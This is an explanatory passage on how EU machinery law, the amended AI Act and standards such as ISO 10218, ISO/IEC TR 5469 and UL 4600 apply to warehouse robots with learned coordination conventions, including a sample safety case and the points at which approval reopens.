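The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, which will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation excludes most road vehicles, aircraft and some household appliances, so it covers the warehouse robots but not driverless taxis.

A notified body must assess any safety component or built-in system that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". A safety function is one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Suppose a safety filter, written in ordinary code, stops robots A and B before they can collide. B's learned habit of waiting for A then mainly affects how fast they get through the crossing, so the manufacturer can argue that it is not a safety function. Without the filter, B's waiting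 might be all that prevents a crash that tips A's load onto somebody, and the manufacturer could hardly make that argument. The same weights may therefore need assessment by a notified body in one design but not in another.

A filter without any machine learning may also need outside assessment if a company sells it separately, because another list in the regulation includes "logic units to ensure safety functions". Manufacturers can assess these units themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (those the EU officially recognises) that cover all the relevant requirements.

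### Networks that stop learning before delivery

Most of the robots described so far keep the same weights after training. It is unclear whether such a frozen network counts as "self-evolving", because the regulation doesn't define the term. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) notes that the regulation also doesn't explain how the behaviour is supposed to evolve.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) partly supports both readings. It justifies outside assessment by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a network is just as opaque after its weights stop changing. But it exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the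 usual sense. The regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from an "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifetime, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking of machines that keep learning.

Specialists also disagree. Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a capability-based reading, under which a system trained before delivery can still count if its designers enabled it to adapt its behaviour using that training. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties, so a frozen network might have only one of them. Stefano Boy, an Italian labour inspector, writes that the lawmakers' position on new technologies "leaves room for confusion".

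Boy also leads the subgroup that is drafting official guidance on AI safety functions. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" among its experts. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the draft still lacked full approval in October 2026, and the four chapters available by mid-November covered other subjects. Even the finished guide will not be binding, as officials confirmed at the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). A manufacturer that relies on a frozen network for a safety function would therefore take a considerable legal risk by skipping the notified body.

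### A team or a set of obstacles

The European Union also counts several machines as one if they serve a common purpose and are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". The manufacturer of such an assembly must assess the risks from interactions between its machines. This definition fits two robots that one company trained together and sells as a team fairly well, even without a central controller, but it fits robots from two companies that share an aisle poorly, because nobody has arranged them as a whole.

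In that case, each company could probably meet its duties without testing its robot with the other's. The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to work in a protected zone or to detect nearby people, animals and other obstacles, or both. An unfamiliar robot therefore counts only as an obstacle, and no rule requires the two robots to have compatible conventions.

Several other requirements matter for learned coordination. Some apply only to self-evolving machines, so the uncertainty about frozen networks affects them too.

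| Requirement | What it means for the warehouse robots | How far learned coordination can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency stop must also stop related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous | Stopping A must stop B if they are carrying a load together | Easily, but it needs a link between the robots |
| A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space | The robots must not leave their permitted area or do other work | Ordinary code can enforce the area, but "task" is harder to define |
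| A self-evolving machine must allow recording of data on safety-related decisions, kept for a year | The operator needs observations, actions and filter corrections | Partly, because a log of inputs and outputs does not give a reason |
| The machine must allow a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload | An investigator can work out which versions met | Easily, if the safety software includes the policy |
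| Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must tell operators what it will do and why | B should signal that it is waiting for A | B can signal that it will stop, but has no written rule to give as its reason |
| Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop, start or move the machine to safety remotely | A person can clear a deadlock | Yes, unless too many robots need help at once |

Mahler points out that users, not manufacturers, often decide a robot's tasks and working area, and change them frequently. A manufacturer could therefore set an outer limit on the working area and let users choose smaller areas within it. But if B learned to give way by backing into a side aisle, a user who closes that aisle may break the convention while staying within the limit.

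### The AI Act after the July 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets additional duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties and changed how they apply to machinery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

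Machinery is no longer one of those products. According to the articles reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. One of those technical requirements, Article 15, covers resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It is relevant to robots whose partners change, but it doesn't specify a test.

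EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives an autonomous anti-collision device as an example of AI that affects safety. It reports that no harmonised standards for AI exist yet under the machinery regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards recognised under the AI Act, and the machinery regulation's safety requirements still apply in full.

The law firm Freshfields describes the change as one of the most contentious parts of the negotiations. Supporters argued that applying both laws would duplicate rules and hinder innovation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the decision concerning, because workers can be seriously injured or killed if AI that protects them fails. Nobody can judge which side was right until the Commission has written the new requirements. For robot teams, the most useful addition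 would be a requirement that manufacturers state which partners they have tested.

### What the technical standards cover

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot. Part 2 covers its use and the robot cell, which is one or more robots with the surrounding equipment and guards. A cell can contain robots that interact, and the company that installs it has to assess the result. But warehouse vehicles such as A and B mostly come under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks and their systems.

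ISO has also been preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must actively balance. A wheeled robot is usually safe when an emergency stop cuts its power, but a humanoid without power falls over. If two humanoids are carrying a wardrobe, stopping one may endanger anyone near the other. The standard's first part deals with the individual robot, so it is unlikely to specify how a pair should stop together.

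ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI and functional safety, is more relevant to the boundary between a policy and its guard. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. IBF Solutions describes the report as the first basis for developing and controlling AI-based safety functions. The report distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI outside it that can still affect it, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. A learned convention operating under a safety filter is an example of the second kind. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have been working on a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set requirements.

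UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for driverless vehicles, requires the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not set a minimum level of driving performance. The safety case can cover a whole fleet, but the developer has to work out how to show that the vehicles coordinate.

| Document | One robot | Robot cell or installation | Fleet with learned conventions |
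|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery regulation | Yes | Yes, if it works as a whole | Possibly, if one company supplies the team |
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Yes | No | No |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | As part of an application | Yes | No specific test for conventions |
| ISO 3691-4 | Yes | Yes, for truck systems | No specific test for conventions |
| ISO 25785-1 (in preparation) | Yes | Not its subject | Not its subject |
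| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Where AI affects a safety function | The same | No specific test for conventions |
| UL 4600 | Yes | Where relevant to the product | The developer can argue it in the safety case |

### Aviation and reinforcement learning

Aviation regulators deal more directly with frozen networks. In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap that separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. That same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning, which applies to models that finish learning before approval.

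EASA's 2024 guidance covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left reinforcement learning for later work. A policy that learned to give way by trial and reward would therefore fall outside the guidance, even if its weights were fixed after training.

In supervised learning, an assessor can examine the training examples, check their labels and look for missing situations. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own examples by acting in a simulator. With several agents, those examples also depend on how the partners behaved at that stage of training. The assessor has to examine the simulator, the reward and the choice of partners instead, because a fault in any of them can produce a bad convention.

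A developer could train a second network to copy the first, which would technically be supervised learning. But the labels would be the first network's choices, so the assessor would still need evidence that those choices were right.

### From AMLAS to AERoS

Engineers at the University of York developed a method for building safety cases for machine learning, which they published in 2021 as AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, each with its own evidence and a template for the argument. At the crossing, they might look like this:

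1. **Scope.** State what the network does, what the filter does, and where the robots will work.
2. **Safety requirements.** Turn "B gives way" into measurable limits, such as a maximum waiting time.
3. **Data.** Show that training and test encounters cover the permitted speeds, loads and arrival times.
4. **Learning.** Justify the choice of network and training method, and record the versions tried.
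5. **Verification.** Test the finished network on encounters that played no part in training.
6. **Deployment.** Show that the network works with the real sensors, brakes and filter, and monitor it in use.

These stages treat the network as a component with requirements of its own, but a convention also depends on the partner's network.

*AERoS*, by Dhaminda Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), adapts AMLAS to robot swarms. It applies the AMLAS stages to emergent behaviour, which arises from the robots' interactions without being directly programmed, and uses a swarm that runs a public cloakroom as its example. It is a better starting point than AMLAS for learned coordination because an engineer can set requirements for the group, such as how often robots collide or block an exit. Both methods organise evidence, but neither can show that a particular convention is safe, so the engineer still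 has to add partner swaps, failure searches and the other tests.

### A sample case for two robots

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use robots A and B in a warehouse where people also walk. Both robots run version 7 of a policy trained with copies of itself, and a braking filter written in ordinary code can override the policy.

| Part of the case | What the manufacturer states | Support |
|---|---|---|
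| Main claim | A and B can share the crossing without unacceptable risk to people | The rest of the case |
| Operating limits | At most 1 metre per second, loads up to 50 kilograms, a dry floor, and no third robot within 6 metres | Speed limiter, load sensor, floor inspections and a gate that holds other robots back |
| Allowed partners | Version 7 only | A version check before a robot enters the area |
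| Contact with people | Each robot stops for a person in its path | Separate laser scanners, tested in the usual way |
| Contact between robots | The filter always leaves both robots room to brake | A calculation, plus braking tests with full loads and measured sensor errors |
| Progress | Fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000 takes over 30 seconds to clear | 3,000 representative encounters on the real floor, all cleared in time |
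| Convention | The later robot waits in every encounter within the limits | **Unsupported**: tests agree with the rule but cover only a sample |
| Monitoring | The operator withdraws approval after eight standoffs in a week | Logs of waiting times, filter corrections and software versions |

With 500 encounters a day, the trial for the progress claim takes six days. Staff can watch every encounter, since a standoff during the trial is more of a nuisance than a danger. The same numbers give a monitoring limit of eight standoffs a week. At the claimed rate of 1 standoff in 1,000 encounters, the operator would expect 3.5 a week, and eight or more would occur by chance in fewer than 3% of weeks, so eight in a week is good evidence that the robots are doing worse than the manufacturer claimed.

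The convention claim is much harder to support because it covers every permitted encounter, not just the average one. If the robots arrive almost simultaneously in 1% of encounters, the trial includes only about 30 such encounters, too few to rule out a high failure rate among them. A proof could cover every permitted encounter, but current methods cannot handle a policy that uses camera images and memory.

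The manufacturer could delete the convention claim, since the filter and scanners don't depend on it. That would be reasonable unless somebody relies on the convention. If the warehouse has trained its staff to expect the later robot to stop, a wrong prediction could put a person in the path of a moving load, with only the scanner left as protection.

### Certify the guard or the convention?

Engineers can justify approving the guard and the operating limits while treating the convention as a matter of performance. If a poor convention only makes the robots slow, the customer can complain or buy different ones. A short filter is also much easier to check than a network, and the evidence for it stays valid when the network is retrained. European machinery law gives manufacturers another reason to work this way, because it requires a notified body only for learned systems that ensure safety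 functions.

This argument assumes that stopping is safe. It usually is in a fenced area with no people, but elsewhere a robot that yields unexpectedly can cause an accident. Suppose a person drives a forklift 0.8 metres behind B, with both moving at 1 metre per second. B's policy makes it give way and stop within 0.25 metres. If the driver takes a second to react and then brakes as hard as B did, the forklift hits B at about 0.9 metres per second. A filter that accounts for only A and B would have allowed B to stop.

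Blocking can also do harm. At the limit in the sample case, the robots would have a standoff every other day. If each lasts five minutes and blocks an escape route, the route is unavailable for about 0.17% of the time. But standoffs could be more likely during a fire, because smoke could blind the cameras and leave both robots waiting in the doorway just when people need it.

A poor convention can also make the guard fail more often. Suppose the guard is a filter that fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. If the robots' convention works well and the filter acts five times a day, it will fail about once in five and a half years. If a new partner has the opposite convention and the filter has to act 500 times a day, it will fail about once every 20 days. The filter is the same, but the original approval was based on far fewer interventions. This is a strong reason to require evidence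 about the convention even where the guard provides the protection.

An approval should always cover the guard, how often it has to act, and how often standoffs occur and how long they last. An assessor can measure these without knowing what rule the robots have learned. The approval also needs evidence about the rule itself when people or other machines rely on it, or when stopping is dangerous. Two humanoids carrying a load downstairs, for example, cannot safely settle a disagreement by standing still. If the manufacturer relies on their learned coordination to prevent a fall, that coordination is a safety function as the European Union defines it, which again raises the question of notified bodies.

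### When approval should reopen

European law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported "slow progress" on guidance about the term.

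A retrained network can fall outside this definition even if its convention is completely different. If the manufacturer planned the update, the original risk assessment should already cover it. But nobody can assess a convention before the network has learned it, so the manufacturer can only commit in advance to the tests that each new version must pass.

| Change | Would European law require a new assessment? | What the operator should reopen |
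|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer installs a planned, retrained version | Usually not as a substantial modification | Standoff rate, filter corrections and tests with every version still in service |
| The warehouse owner retrains the policy | Only if it meets the full definition | The same, plus the evidence on training |
| Another company's robot starts using the aisle | Probably not for the existing robots, unless the owner creates a new assembly | Partner tests and any assumption in the filter about how the other robot brakes |
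| The number of robots doubles | Probably not, if each robot is unchanged | Operating limits, tests with three or more robots, and the filter's record in crowds |
| A supplier changes the brakes or sensors | Only if it meets the full definition | The filter calculation and braking tests |

Denser traffic is easy to overlook because the robots themselves have not changed. Going from 10 robots to 20 on the same floor raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. If encounters rise in proportion, standoffs become about four times as frequent even if the convention works as well as before. The number of possible groups of three rises from 120 to 1,140, so three-robot encounters, which the sample case excluded, could become routine. More robots can also invalidate the evidence for the guard, as simulations by Kim and colleagues showed for a barrier filter without a braking backup.

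An operator can avoid repeating every test after a change by recording which conditions each piece of evidence depends on. A new version of the policy leaves the braking tests valid, but worn tyres put both the braking tests and the partner tests in doubt, because slower braking can change which robot gives way. The preamble to the machinery regulation similarly states that, after a substantial modification, nobody has to repeat tests on unaffected machines in an assembly. With learned coordination, however, new weights in robot A can change what robot B does, so an assessor should not treat B as unaffected just because its software is the same.
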